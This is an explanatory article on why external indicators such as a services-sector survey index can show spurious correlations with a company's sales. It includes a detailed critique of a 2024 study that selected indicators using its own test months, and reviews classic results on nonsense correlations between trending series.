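# Spurious correlation in external indicators used to forecast sales

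## What is an external indicator, and when is its correlation with sales spurious?

An external indicator is a data series from outside a company's own sales record that a forecaster uses to help predict those sales. Examples include business surveys, interest rates, commodity prices, weather and advertising budgets. Companies use sales forecasts to plan production, stock and staffing, and the simplest forecasts use only past sales. Adding an external indicator makes sense if it carries information about the coming months that past sales lack.

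A correlation between an indicator and sales is spurious when it holds in past data but gives no information about future sales. This can happen because both series rose over the same period or peaked in the same season, or because the indicator was the best match among hundreds of candidates. Döring, Grumbach and Reusch (2024), in *Optimizing Sales Forecasts through Automated Integration of Market Indicators*, encountered such a correlation when an index of the services sector seemed to improve their sales forecast for industrial cleaning products.

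### One sales series, forecast twice

*Causal models and predictors*, a textbook chapter, works through an example using one product's monthly sales and advertising spending from January 2005 to August 2021. Sales are the target series, the one to be predicted. The months up to August 2020 are the training months, used to fit the model, and the following twelve are the test months, used to measure its errors. The model forecasts one month ahead, takes in that month's actual figures, and then forecasts the next (a rolling-origin evaluation).

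The usual yardstick is the mean absolute error, or MAE. For n test months with sales y and forecasts f,

MAE = (|y₁ − f₁| + … + |yₙ − fₙ|) / n

Suppose sales over three months were 100, 120 and 80 units and the forecasts were 110, 114 and 88. The forecasts missed by 10, 6 and 8 units, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 8 units. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by that month's sales before averaging. The misses here are 10%, 5% and 10% of sales, so the MAPE is 8.3%. MAPE can be used to compare forecasts for products with high and low sales, but it can't be calculated if any month has zero sales.

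The first forecast in the textbook example uses exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past sales that gives recent months the most weight. This is an own-history forecast, and its MAE over the test months is 4,810. The second forecast uses advertising instead, through a regression equation:

salesₜ = a₀ + a₁ × advertisingₜ + errorₜ

Fitting picks the a₀ and a₁ that minimize the sum of squared errors in the training months. In the first round, this gives a₀ = 4,241.03 and a₁ = 48.77. Here a₁ is the regression coefficient, so one more unit of advertising goes with 48.77 more units of sales on average. For a month with advertising of 200, the forecast is 4,241 + 48.77 × 200, or about 13,995. The MAE of these forecasts is 1,954, about 59% below the own-history figure. The indicator's predictive value is this reduction in error on unseen months, compared with the best own-history forecast.

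The correlation coefficient r is a different number. For two series x and y with averages x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to +1 and measures how closely the points lie along a straight line, however steep the line is. The r between sales and advertising in the same month is 0.87. But r can fail to detect a relationship that is not a straight line. At a mountain resort, for example, sunscreen sells well to skiers in cold months and to hikers in hot ones, so r between temperature and sales is about zero even though temperature helps forecast sales.

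Two details of the advertising example also matter for economic indicators. First, the correlation between sales and the *previous* month's advertising is 0.00, so the whole gain depends on knowing next month's budget. A firm usually knows its own budget, but nobody knows next month's reading of an economic index, so the forecaster has to use the index's earlier values or forecast the index as well. Second, adding a separate effect for each calendar month made the forecast less accurate, raising the MAE to 2,590, and so did averaging the two original forecasts, which gave 2,861. One product and twelve test months are too few to show how much a typical firm would gain.

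### Trend, random walk and stationary series

Whether a high r means anything depends a lot on how the two series move over time. A trend is a long-lasting upward or downward movement. A random walk is a series whose next value is its last value plus a random step:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + eₜ

If the steps have a constant average c, so that yₜ = c + yₜ₋₁ + eₜ, the random walk has drift. Even without drift, the series has no tendency to return to its starting value, so it can move far in one direction and look like a trend on a chart.

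A stationary series has a mean, variance and autocorrelation (its correlation with its own earlier values) that stay the same over time. A random walk is not stationary, but its month-to-month changes are, as long as they are independent and keep the same average and spread. Forecasters often work with changes for this reason. The formula for r compares each value with the series' average, but a random walk has no fixed average, so the average used depends on which years the forecaster looks at.

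### From survey answers to a services index

An index of the services sector is based on a monthly survey of managers. A typical question on output is whether business activity has "risen, fallen, or stayed unchanged over the past month" (Erik, Lombardi and colleagues, 2019, *Financial conditions and purchasing managers' indices*). Managers report only the direction of a change, so a firm that lost 1% of its business gives the same answer as a firm that lost 40%. The index therefore measures how widespread a change is and only indirectly how large it is.

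The European Commission's monthly survey has a nominal sample of about 47,000 services firms, though the number that actually reply is roughly 30% lower. It covers hotels, haulage, software, and services to buildings, a category that includes cleaning firms. The European Commission's *The Joint Harmonised EU Programme of Business and Consumer Surveys* (2023), its user guide, sets out the steps. National institutes work out the percentage of firms giving each answer, often with more weight for larger firms, and the Commission averages the national results using country weights. If P is the percentage answering "up", E "unchanged" and M "down", the balance is

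B = P − M

According to the European Commission's *General information* page, the Services Confidence Indicator is the plain average of three balances: the business situation over the past three months, demand over the past three months, and expected demand over the next three. Each balance runs from −100 to +100, and zero means that as many firms report a rise as a fall. Because the questions span three months, successive readings cover overlapping periods, which tends to make the indicator move smoothly.

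Purchasing managers' indices, or PMIs, turn the same kind of answers into a diffusion index:

D = P + E/2

Since P, E and M add up to 100, the diffusion index equals 50 + B/2. A month with 30% up, 50% unchanged and 20% down gives a balance of +10 and a diffusion index of 55. The two measures give the same information on different scales, with "no change" at 0 for the balance and 50 for the diffusion index. A diffusion index of 50 means that rises and falls are equally common, so individual firms may still be reporting changes.

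The published figure can differ considerably from this simple sum because of seasonal adjustment, which removes the part of a movement that recurs every year. In December 2025, 16.4% of US services respondents reported higher new export orders, 75.5% the same and 8.1% lower. The formula gives 54.2, which matches the figure in *Services PMI® at 54.4%*, the monthly report of the Institute for Supply Management (ISM), a US association. For business activity, the formula gives 52.9, but ISM published a seasonally adjusted 56.0. The unadjusted figure fell from 53.9 in November to 52.9 in December, while the adjusted figure rose from 54.5 to 56.0. A forecaster who uses this index is therefore relying on the statisticians' estimate of what is normal for December as well as the managers' answers.

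Series with nearly the same name can also measure different things. ISM's Services PMI is an equally weighted average of four diffusion indexes (business activity, new orders, employment and supplier deliveries). S&P Global's headline services index is based only on the business activity question.

Forecasters like these indices mainly because they are monthly and early. Official industrial production figures often arrive five to seven weeks after the month they describe, according to Erik and colleagues, whereas PMIs come out right after it ends. S&P Global releases its services PMI on the third working day, and a "flash" estimate based on 85 to 90 percent of the replies about a week earlier, according to its *PMI FAQ*. It released the final eurozone services reading for November 2026 on 3 December, at 51.4 against a first estimate of 51.2, according to trend.at's *Eurozone* (2026). The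 Commission published its November sentiment indicator, which combines services with other sectors and consumers, earlier still, on 27 November, and cut October's value by 0.4 points, according to trend.at's *Wirtschaftsstimmung in Eurozone trübt sich erneut ein* (2026).

That revision is small, but others are larger. In April 2022 the Commission changed its seasonal adjustment method and revised all of its seasonally adjusted survey results. Anyone who tests an index on today's database may be testing numbers that no forecaster had at the time.

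Erik and colleagues cite numerous studies in which PMIs gave accurate early estimates of GDP, which is decent evidence that PMIs track the economy as a whole. They do not necessarily track one company's sales. A company also knows its own November sales at about the time the November index is published, so early publication alone gives the index no advantage over a forecast based on the company's own sales history.

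An index between 0 and 100 cannot trend forever, but it can trend for years. The twelve-month average of ISM's US services index fell from 62.6 in February 2022 to 51.7 in December 2025. A company with four years of sales data could easily have a product whose sales declined over the same period for unrelated reasons.

### Causing sales and forecasting them

Discussions of indicators often run two questions together. One is whether the indicator causes sales, so that changing it would change them. The other is whether knowing it lowers the forecast error. The answers can differ, which leaves four combinations:

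| | Helps to forecast | Does not help to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes the target** | A price cut that a shop has already scheduled for next month, and next month's sales | The sunshine of a day three months away, and that day's garden furniture sales |
| **Does not cause the target** | Ice-cream sales at a beach resort, and drownings there | A child's height, and the sales of a growing shop |

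The ice-cream example comes from *Correlation, causation and forecasting*, a section of another forecasting textbook. People buy more ice cream and swim more on hot days, so the weather is a common cause of ice-cream sales and drownings, and a model that uses ice-cream sales can give reasonable forecasts of drownings. Sunshine is the reverse case because it increases garden furniture sales but doesn't help forecast them three months ahead, when nobody can predict a particular day's weather any better than the season already does. An indicator's place in the table depends on how far ahead the forecast is, and for a forecast three days ahead, sunshine belongs in the left-hand column.

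An indicator's usefulness also depends on what else the forecaster knows. *Causal models and predictors* cites a correlation of 0.62 between the number of storks in a country and its birth rate. Someone with no other data could use the number of storks to improve a guess about births. But larger countries have more of both, so country size would probably predict births better, and a forecaster who knew it would have little use for the stork count. Sales forecasters nearly always have past sales, which are a strong predictor, so an indicator can correlate closely with sales and still add nothing to the forecast.

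The forecaster's sense of "spurious" is therefore narrower than the everyday one. Many people call any correlation without a causal link spurious, which would include the one between ice creams and drownings. In forecasting, that correlation is genuine because it helps predict sales. The correlation between the child's height and the shop's sales is spurious. It exists only because both have been rising, and it can't help predict the month when sales will stall.

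Causes still matter to a forecaster because a relationship with a known mechanism is more likely to last, and looking for the mechanism often leads to a better input. For example, temperature and visitor numbers would probably predict drownings better than ice-cream sales.

### Three sources of coincidence

The child's height is an example of shared drift. Two series that each trend or wander can be highly correlated over a few years even if they are unconnected.

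A shared yearly cycle has a similar effect. Hot weather and ice-cream sales both peak in summer, so part of their correlation comes only from the time of year. A model that already includes a seasonal pattern may gain nothing from a temperature series, even though the raw correlation is high.

The remaining source of spurious correlation is searching among many candidate series, where the fault lies more with the search than with any single series. Statistical offices publish thousands of monthly series. *Causal models and predictors* warns that, among enough of them, some are bound to match past sales well by chance, and that people are good at inventing a reason afterwards. Every new input changes the estimated effect of all the others, so including a meaningless series adds noise throughout the model and can make the forecast worse.

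## Why did a services index seem to improve a forecast of cleaning-product sales?

The services index probably seemed to improve the forecast because of how it was chosen. Döring and colleagues tried 48 indicators, kept the one that most reduced the forecast error over twelve months, and then reported the error for those same months. A search like that usually finds an indicator that seems to help, even if none of them is useful. The index may still carry real information, since hotels, caterers and cleaning firms buy cleaning products, but nothing in the study can confirm it.

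### From 7,550 datasets to 48 candidates

The company is a medium-sized German maker of cleaning supplies and cleaning machines for businesses, with monthly sales figures from 2016 onwards. Döring and colleagues chose three of its products, each with some sales in every month. They left out products with roughly constant sales, because a simple method would already forecast those well. That is sensible for comparing models, but it also means that every target series had some movement that an outside series could match by chance.

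The candidate indicators came from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Of its 7,550 datasets, 273 had monthly figures. The researchers kept 133 that seemed relevant to the business, and 48 of those went back to 2016. These 48 datasets held 11,944 series, about 250 each. Series from the same dataset often moved alike, so the researchers took one from each dataset, but they don't explain how they picked it.

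Döring and colleagues also don't record which series they took from the services dataset. It holds six monthly indicators, according to *Business surveys*, a public listing of its contents: past demand, expected demand, the past business situation, expected employment, expected prices and the overall confidence indicator. They describe their index as built from answers on all of these topics plus uncertainty, which reads more like a summary of the questionnaire than a description of one series. The choice matters because the six don't always move together. In July 2021, for example, EU services managers lowered their expectations of demand while their price expectations rose steeply for the fifth month in a row, according to the European Commission's *Business and consumer survey results for July 2021* (2021). Anyone who wants to rerun the experiment has to guess the series and the country,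 or ask Döring and colleagues.

### Two models and four ways of choosing indicators

The researchers used two forecasting models. SARIMAX, which extends a statistical method from the 1970s, predicts the next change in sales as a weighted sum of past changes, past forecast errors and any external indicators the forecaster supplies. NeuralProphet, a 2021 model, adds up separate estimates for trend, season, recent sales and external indicators. The researchers left NeuralProphet on its default settings, as a business user probably would.

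Each model made a single forecast, from the end of April 2021, covering the next twelve months. The training data began in either January 2016 (64 months) or January 2019 (28 months). Three products and two training periods give six datasets, so the two models give twelve comparisons for each way of choosing indicators.

Forecasting all twelve months from a single origin is a weaker test than the rolling-origin evaluation in the advertising example. A forecast that started too low could stay too low all year, so the twelve monthly errors are closer to one trial than to twelve.

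A twelve-month forecast with an indicator also needs the indicator's next twelve values, which nobody had in April 2021. For SARIMAX, the researchers extended each indicator with a straight line fitted by regression. This avoids using later readings, but it means the forecast uses little of the index except its trend. However, the researchers downloaded the figures in September 2023, after the Commission's April 2022 revision. They don't say whether they used one of the seasonally adjusted series that the revision changed.

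They compared four ways of choosing indicators:

- **Correlation.** Keep indicators whose r with sales is above 0.75, then narrow these down to ones that correlate with each other at less than 0.30. The more usual limits of 0.80 and 0.20 would have left most datasets with no indicators at all.
- **LASSO.** Fit a regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and keep the indicators that remain.
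- **Judgement.** Read through the 48 candidates and keep those that seem relevant to the company. The researchers kept 18.
- **Forward selection.** Try each of the 48 alone and keep the one with the lowest MAE on the test months. Then try each of the other 47 alongside it, and so on.

A full run of forward selection takes 48 + 47 + … + 1 = 1,176 fits for each model on each dataset. The researchers kept the combination with the lowest test MAE of all those tried. For SARIMAX, trained on the first product's 64 training months, that was the services index alone.

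### The results

The tables give the MAE over the test months, with the number of indicators in brackets. Döring and colleagues rescaled the data, so the errors are not in units sold. The scale probably runs from 0 to 100, judging by the size of the errors.

| SARIMAX | Product 1, 64 months | Product 1, 28 months | Product 2, 64 months | Product 2, 28 months | Product 3, 64 months | Product 3, 28 months |
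|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indicators | 6.35 | 14.08 | 5.66 | 16.84 | 15.43 | 16.16 |
| Correlation | 7.38 (3) | 26.47 (4) | 6.37 (3) | 5.78 (4) | 11.73 (3) | 10.62 (4) |
| LASSO | 13.52 (3) | 15.38 (10) | 5.05 (9) | 4.98 (1) | 15.43 (0) | 23.38 (16) |
| Judgement | 13.99 (18) | 18.11 (18) | 7.37 (18) | 8.73 (18) | 10.67 (18) | 26.97 (18) |
| Forward selection | 5.64 (1) | 5.94 (15) | 2.83 (13) | 2.63 (16) | 6.35 (26) | 4.22 (14) |

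| NeuralProphet | Product 1, 64 months | Product 1, 28 months | Product 2, 64 months | Product 2, 28 months | Product 3, 64 months | Product 3, 28 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No indicators | 11.14 | 13.65 | 3.75 | 9.08 | 17.53 | 9.06 |
| Correlation | 14.11 (3) | 11.60 (4) | 4.78 (3) | 7.02 (4) | 19.28 (3) | 11.24 (4) |
| LASSO | 14.55 (3) | 13.60 (10) | 5.73 (9) | 6.29 (1) | 17.31 (0) | 28.79 (16) |
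| Judgement | 10.13 (18) | 16.10 (18) | 2.97 (18) | 16.07 (18) | 28.30 (18) | 18.23 (18) |
| Forward selection | 9.16 (28) | 9.09 (14) | 2.90 (17) | 3.36 (8) | 8.14 (14) | 8.49 (14) |

The services index is the only indicator in the first column of the SARIMAX table. It lowered the MAE by 11%, from 6.35 to 5.64, which is the second-smallest percentage gain from forward selection. The largest gain, which lowered the MAE from 16.84 to 2.63, came from fitting 16 indicators to 28 months of data, or fewer than two months per indicator.

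Forward selection beat the model without indicators in all twelve comparisons. The other three methods did so in 14 out of 36. In one of those 14 wins, for product 3 with 64 training months, LASSO selected no indicators, yet NeuralProphet's error fell from 17.53 to 17.31. The inputs were the same, so the difference is presumably random variation between training runs. LASSO also selected no indicators for SARIMAX on the same data, which gave an exact tie. Without these two cases, the three methods won 13 out of 34 comparisons.

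Even that count favors the indicators, because it compares each model only with itself, not with the best forecast from past sales alone. The test months are the same for both training periods, so a company forecasting product 2 could have used NeuralProphet with 64 months of data, which had an error of 3.75, instead of SARIMAX with 28 months, which had an error of 16.84. The three other methods beat the lowest no-indicator error for a product only once in 36 tries, when the researchers' own picks lowered NeuralProphet's error on product 2 to 2.97. This comparison is harsh because the benchmark is picked with hindsight, and it assumes that the researchers rescaled sales in the same way for both training periods. But it suggests that many of the 14 wins came from improving a poor forecast that better use of past sales would also have improved.

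Döring and colleagues interpret the tables more favourably. They say LASSO's gains with SARIMAX, on two of the six datasets, may be random, but think it reasonable to assume that the correlation method's gains on three are not. Chance alone would produce three out of six on average if gains and losses were equally likely. The researchers also note that their own judgement gave the worst forecasts, and advise testing many unconventional indicators instead of narrowing the list by hand too early. That advice doesn't follow from the tables, because forward selection used the test months to choose its indicators and the researchers did not.

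### The same twelve months, used twice

Döring and colleagues recognized the danger of overfitting, which means fitting quirks of the data at hand that won't recur. They write that optimizing an out-of-sample error "was supposed to avoid this problem", but it did so only partly. The models' weights could not adapt to the test months because they were set using only the training months. But the list of indicators could still adapt, because the researchers chose both the indicators and how many to keep by the forecast error on the test months.

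This also makes the score of twelve out of twelve unsurprising. Each candidate moves the forecast up or down. Forward selection fails to beat the model without indicators only if none of the 48 candidates, alone or in any combination tried, moves the forecast closer to actual sales. With that many tries, some improvement is close to certain even if none of the series is informative.

*Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (Aitken, Tippett and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that is almost the same. A group trains a model of extreme rain on data from 2000 to 2020 and reports good results for 2021 to 2025. A funder pays to send the forecasts to farmers, and they turn out much worse. It emerges that the group had used the 2021 to 2025 results to decide which inputs to include, so these years were "no longer a clean test set". Aitken and colleagues ask forecasters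 to disclose any choices they made using test data. To their credit, Döring and colleagues do, and readers could not spot the problem otherwise.

Choosing predictors with the same data used to test the model can greatly inflate its score. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper about a forecasting app, gives an example with 80 rows of data and 120 predictors that are pure noise. The score is the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The model was tested on one held-out part of the data after another. When the predictors were chosen once, using all the rows, the AUC was 0.77. When they were chosen again for each test, without the held-out part, it was 0.42. The bias in monthly sales forecasts should be in the same direction, though not of the same size.

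*The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (2026) recommends the usual remedy, which is to set aside a final stretch of data that plays no part in any modelling choice. Such data was probably available here. The test months ended in April 2022, and the company should have recorded about 16 more months of sales by the time the researchers downloaded the indicators in September 2023. If the services index had lowered the error in those months too, the case for it would be much stronger.

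The researchers used the test months for forward selection and also to choose SARIMAX's own settings, mainly by minimizing the test MAE. The resulting model uses 62 past changes in sales and four past forecast errors, so it has 66 weights to estimate, but 64 months of sales contain only 63 monthly changes. A model with more weights than data points can reproduce almost any history, and how well it then forecasts is partly luck. Döring and colleagues acknowledge that a fit as close as SARIMAX's on this dataset "may occur randomly". So the 6.35 without the index probably also overstates the model's accuracy, and luck affects both figures behind the 0.71 gap.

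They add that including the index changed the forecast but not the fit to the training months. The model already had 66 weights, so there was hardly anything left for the index to explain. They give only this one set of settings, which uses 62 past changes. The 28-month datasets contain fewer changes than that, so it's unclear what settings they used for those.

### The trend that should already have gone

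Döring and colleagues say the link between the services index and cleaning products is not "intuitively clear" and suggest that the index may have improved the forecast by chance, because its trend resembled that of the product's sales. On their chart, the forecast with the index rises slightly more steeply than the one without it, most visibly at a sales peak in March 2022.

The explanation is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of their data preparation, which included removing linear trends as well as smoothing and rescaling. Removing a linear trend means fitting a straight line to a series by least squares and keeping only the deviations from the line, which have no slope. If the researchers had done this to the index over the training months, then extended it by fitting another straight line to the same months, the extension would have been exactly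 flat and could not have added an upward trend to the forecast.

So either the paper's description doesn't match what the researchers did, or the two lines cover different periods. The researchers may have removed the trend over all months, including the test months, extended the index from only its most recent readings, or skipped the step for these runs. It isn't clear from the paper which explanation is right.

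Removing a straight-line trend also doesn't remove a slump and a recovery. Services firms across Europe went through both between early 2020 and mid-2021, and because the paper's chart starts in 2020, the recovery looks like a trend. The "trend" that the index shared with sales was therefore plausibly a rebound of about a year rather than a long-run drift.

A smaller worry is that the smoothing and rescaling may have let information from the test period into the training data. *4Cast Lab* recommends calculating the scale from the training data and applying it unchanged to the test data, but Döring and colleagues don't say whether they did this. If they smoothed the whole series at once, using averages across neighbouring months, the last training months would include some information from the test period.

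### Three readings of the gain

If the index did lower the error for some reason other than the choice of months, there are at least three possible explanations: a coincidental trend, the reopening after the lockdowns, and real demand from service firms. Döring and colleagues raise only the coincidental trend and do not test the other two.

One possible explanation is that sales happened to rise in the months when the index pointed up, and would have matched any other series with a similar slope. Other results in the study fit this explanation well. For the same product, the correlation method selected crude oil supply, crude oil imports and industrial import prices when the training period was 64 months, but food prices, retail sales and two interest rates when it was 28 months. If these indicators had a stable link with the product's sales, some of them should have appeared on both lists,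 but none did. Coincidence also requires the fewest assumptions. If it is the right explanation, the index will not help the next time sales and the services sector move in different directions.

Pandemic closures and the reopening that followed could have moved both the index and the product's sales. The German services confidence indicator fell to −13.6 in January 2021, then climbed to 5.4 in April and 23.8 in June, according to the European Commission. In *Eurozone economic sentiment rises to second highest on record*, the Dutch bank ING attributed the June jump in eurozone services confidence to businesses reopening. Döring and colleagues mention a dip in the product's sales in 2020, which they blame on the economic crisis.

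A services index that picked up the reopening in April 2021 would have had some real predictive value at that moment, because it would have pointed to a recovery that past sales might not yet have shown. But the reopening was a single event, and a model fitted to it would have learned how sales behave when lockdowns end, which helps little in an ordinary year. Euronews (2021) reported that the boost from reopening was already beginning to fade by the end of July 2021.

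This reading is also harder to apply to cleaning products, because the pandemic raised demand for some of them. Business customers spent an estimated €8.8 billion on professional cleaning and hygiene products in 2020, up from €7.8 billion in 2019, according to *Market and economic data* from A.I.S.E., the industry's European trade association. Demand from healthcare grew by 67%, while closures hurt building care, catering and laundries. Confidence in services fell in May 2020 to its lowest point since at least 2000. The index and the cleaning market as a whole therefore moved in opposite directions that year, and a common cause could have pushed this product and the index the same way only if the product's buyers were mostly offices, hotels and kitchens. The paper doesn't identify the product or its buyers.

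**Demand from service firms.** Hotels, restaurants and contract cleaners use more cleaning products when they are busier. The European Commission's services survey covers all three and asks about expected demand, so its answers could plausibly change a little before the firms' orders do. This would make the index useful in ordinary years too, although a lead of a few months would be of limited help in a twelve-month forecast.

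The possible strength of the effect again depends on who the customers are. Kitchens and catering accounted for about €1.9 billion of an €8.7 billion market in 2022, according to A.I.S.E.'s *The professional cleaning & hygiene products industry* (2023). Healthcare accounted for as much, but the services survey does not cover hospitals. Another €1.5 billion went on technical cleaning, such as cleaning metal parts and cooling-water systems, mostly in factories and power plants.

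Forward selection chose arrivals at tourist accommodation as one of NeuralProphet's indicators for the same product. Döring and colleagues had left arrivals out of their own list because they seemed to have nothing to do with industrial cleaning supplies. But hotel guests create laundry, dishes and bathrooms to clean, so arrivals are arguably a more direct measure of demand than the services index. Arrivals also collapsed in the lockdowns and recovered afterwards, so they fit the reopening explanation just as well.

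The company probably has the data to tell these two explanations apart. Its database can break sales down by sector and customer group, and the European Commission publishes survey results for individual branches and for services as a whole. If demand from service firms links the index to sales, orders from hotels should follow hotel managers' survey answers more closely than orders from factories do, and the link should also appear between 2016 and 2019, before any lockdown.

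## Why do unrelated series that trend or drift look related?

Two series that drift tend to look related because each spends long stretches moving one way. Over a few years, most pairs of such stretches run either together or in opposite directions, so r is often far from zero. The usual significance tests don't detect this because they assume the months are independent, when most of each month's value carries over from the month before. The services index and the cleaning-product sales may have been such a pair.

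### Weddings and death rates

Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, compared the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England with the death rate from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. Yule imagined an enthusiast crediting both declines to the progress of science, but he thought the correlation was "simply sheer nonsense".

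The ordinary test instead implied that the correlation was not due to chance. For n unrelated pairs of observations, r varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.147 for 46 years. An r of 0.95 is 6.45 times that standard deviation, so under this test the odds against getting it by chance are many millions to one.

Yule disagreed with people who attributed such correlations to the common influence of time, because time by itself causes nothing. He thought the correlation was due to chance and would vanish over a much longer record, so the formula for how large chance correlations can be had to be badly wrong. That formula holds only if each observation is independent of the one before, but the Church's share of marriages fell year after year.

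Yule compared two identical waves, one running a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their r is exactly zero over a whole cycle, but in a window one-tenth of a cycle long, each wave is nearly a straight line, so r is usually close to +1 or −1, depending on where the window falls. A company faces much the same problem when it has one or two years of sales data in a market that cycles over ten years or more.

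Yule also ran simulations by hand. For each of three kinds of series, he calculated 600 correlations between unrelated stretches of ten values. When the values were independent, fewer than 1% of the correlations were above 0.8 or below −0.8. For random walks, the share was 12%. For series in which a rise also tended to follow a rise, and a fall to follow a fall, it was 58%, and correlations near +1 and −1 were the most common.

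Smoothing can turn a random walk into the kind of series that gave 58%. In a three-month average of a random walk, successive monthly changes have a correlation of about 0.67. Döring and colleagues smoothed their series before comparing them. The overlapping three-month questions in the European Commission's services survey probably have a similar effect when underlying business activity behaves like a random walk.

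### Fifty months are not fifty facts

Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, took up the same problem in regression. They generated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one member of each pair on the other. The usual test divides the estimated coefficient by its standard error, which is meant to measure how far the estimate typically strays by chance:

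t = a₁ / SE(a₁), where SE(a₁) = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

Here s is the typical size of the residuals, which are the fitted equation's errors in the training months. A t-ratio beyond about ±2 counts as significant at the 5% level because only 5% of unrelated pairs should produce one, but about three-quarters of the unrelated pairs did.

A larger experiment used up to five unrelated random walks as inputs, then repeated the regressions on the changes from one value to the next. R² is the share of the target's variation that the equation reproduces, and corrected R² lowers that figure to account for the number of inputs.

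| Unrelated inputs | False findings, levels | Average corrected R², levels | False findings, changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 0.34 | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 | 6% |

Five series with no connection to the target reproduced 59% of its variation on average. The percentages are rough because each comes from only 100 simulations. In *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, McCallum (2010) tested 10,000 pairs with one input and 50 values and found a false relation in 67% of them, which is still 13 times the rate the test is supposed to give.

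The absolute value of the t-ratio in the first experiment should have averaged 0.8, but it averaged 4.5. The standard error was therefore too small by a factor of 5.6, and the right threshold for significance would have been about 11.2 instead of 2.

The standard error formula is right only if the residuals are independent. But if the indicator has no real effect, the residuals are the target series minus a constant, and the target is a random walk. Suppose a product sells about 1,000 units a month and the figure moves by about 10 from one month to the next. June's sales are then nearly the same as May's, yet the formula treats the two months as independent observations.

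Granger and Newbold quote a formula for how much evidence this repetition costs. If two unrelated series each have a correlation of φ between neighbouring values, and the correlation fades steadily at longer gaps, then approximately

variance of r = (1/n) × (1 + φ²) / (1 − φ²)

For φ = 0.9, the second factor is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5, so 50 months are equivalent to about 5 independent observations. The formula breaks down as φ approaches 1 and the series becomes a random walk, but the simulated factor of 5.6 gives a rough answer for that case. Its square is about 31, so 50 months of a random walk are equivalent to fewer than two independent observations, and any two points lie exactly on a straight line whether or not the series are related.

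### Longer records make it worse

More data is the natural remedy for a doubtful result, but it doesn't work for random walks. The share of false findings in McCallum's simulations rose from 67% with 50 values to 77% with 100 and 93% with 1,000. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, had supplied the theory. He proved that the t-ratio never settles into a stable distribution in this case, and that it grows without limit as the sample grows. For a sample of T months,

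size of t ∝ √T

so four times as many months doubles the typical t-ratio.

The standard error of the slope a₁ is s/√Σ(x − x̄)², where s is the typical size of the residuals. When both series are random walks, the residuals wander, so s grows like √T, where T is the number of observations. The sum has T terms, each growing like T, so its square root also grows like T. The standard error therefore shrinks like √T/T, or 1/√T. In a sound regression with an irrelevant input, a₁ shrinks towards zero at the same rate, so the t-ratio stays about the same size. With two random walks, a₁ differs from pair to pair but doesn't shrink as the record gets longer, so dividing it by a shrinking standard error gives an ever larger t-ratio.

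Drift makes the t-ratio grow faster as the record lengthens. When both random walks have drift, the t-ratio grows in proportion to the number of observations, so doubling the record doubles the ratio, according to *Spurious Regression* (Ventosa-Santaulària, 2008), a survey of the theory. Over a long period, the drift swamps the random steps, both series look like straight lines, and R² approaches 1. One of the survey's examples is a 1980 regression in which the econometrician David Hendry related the UK price level to cumulative rainfall. Cumulative rainfall rises over time because each month's rain adds to the total, even though monthly rainfall has almost no trend.

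A strong correlation between trending series is weak evidence even when a link is plausible. *A Primer on Spurious Statistical Significance in Time Series Regressions* (Deng, 2015) describes an American antitrust case about optical disk drives. An expert for the plaintiffs used correlations to argue that rigged prices paid by Dell and HP had affected the prices other buyers paid. The judge noted that strong correlations would have arisen anyway, because drive prices had been falling for years.

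### Series that wander but come back

Survey indices and unemployment rates may be stationary and still take years to return to their average. In *Spurious Regressions with Stationary Series*, Granger, Hyung and Jeon (1998) found a milder form of the same problem in such series. The table combines their figures for long records with the equivalent number of independent observations in 50 months of data, calculated with the formula above.

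| Correlation between neighbouring months (φ) | Independent observations in 50 months | False findings at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5% |
| 0.25 | 44 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 30 | 13% |
| 0.75 | 14 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 5 | 53% |

The problem is milder because the rate of false findings doesn't rise towards 100% as the record grows. But it doesn't fall either, and in the simulations it was about the same for 100 values as for 10,000.

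Unrelated series look related in this way only when both are persistent, meaning that neighbouring values are correlated. When one of the two was not persistent, the rate of false findings stayed near 5%, even if the other was a random walk. The risk is therefore fairly low for a product whose sales jump about from month to month, and higher for one with a smooth sales history. Smoothing also creates this risk, because a rolling three-month total of pure noise is persistent. Two such totals gave a false relation in 17% to 21% of cases.

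Some software offers standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. Granger and colleagues found that one version helped only partly. With 100 values and φ = 0.9, it cut false findings from 52% to 31%. For random walks of the same length, the rate was still 62% with these standard errors.

### Cars, commodities and share prices

Experts have made this mistake too. In *Lagged Relationships in Economic Forecasting*, Coen, Gomme and Kendall (1969) tried to forecast the Financial Times index of ordinary shares, starting with 18 candidate series, from bank lending to brick production. Much of their early work was drawing the series on transparencies and sliding one over another until the bumps matched. They then calculated the correlation at each lag and used a regression program to choose among the lags near the peak correlation.

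One of the resulting equations, fitted to 51 quarters from 1954 to 1966, was

share indexₜ = 653 + 0.00047 × UK car productionₜ₋₆ − 6.13 × commodity pricesₜ₋₇

where t−6 means six quarters earlier. R² was 0.90, and the t-ratios were 14.1 and −9.9. The equation was attractive to a forecaster because it used only old readings, so it could look more than a year ahead without anyone having to forecast car production first.

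Early in 1967, the researchers used it to forecast a serious fall in share prices before the end of the year. Instead, the index rose from 318.5 in the first quarter to 397.8 in the last. They attributed this to a change in how the government was running the economy around the devaluation of the pound, and looked for more variables.

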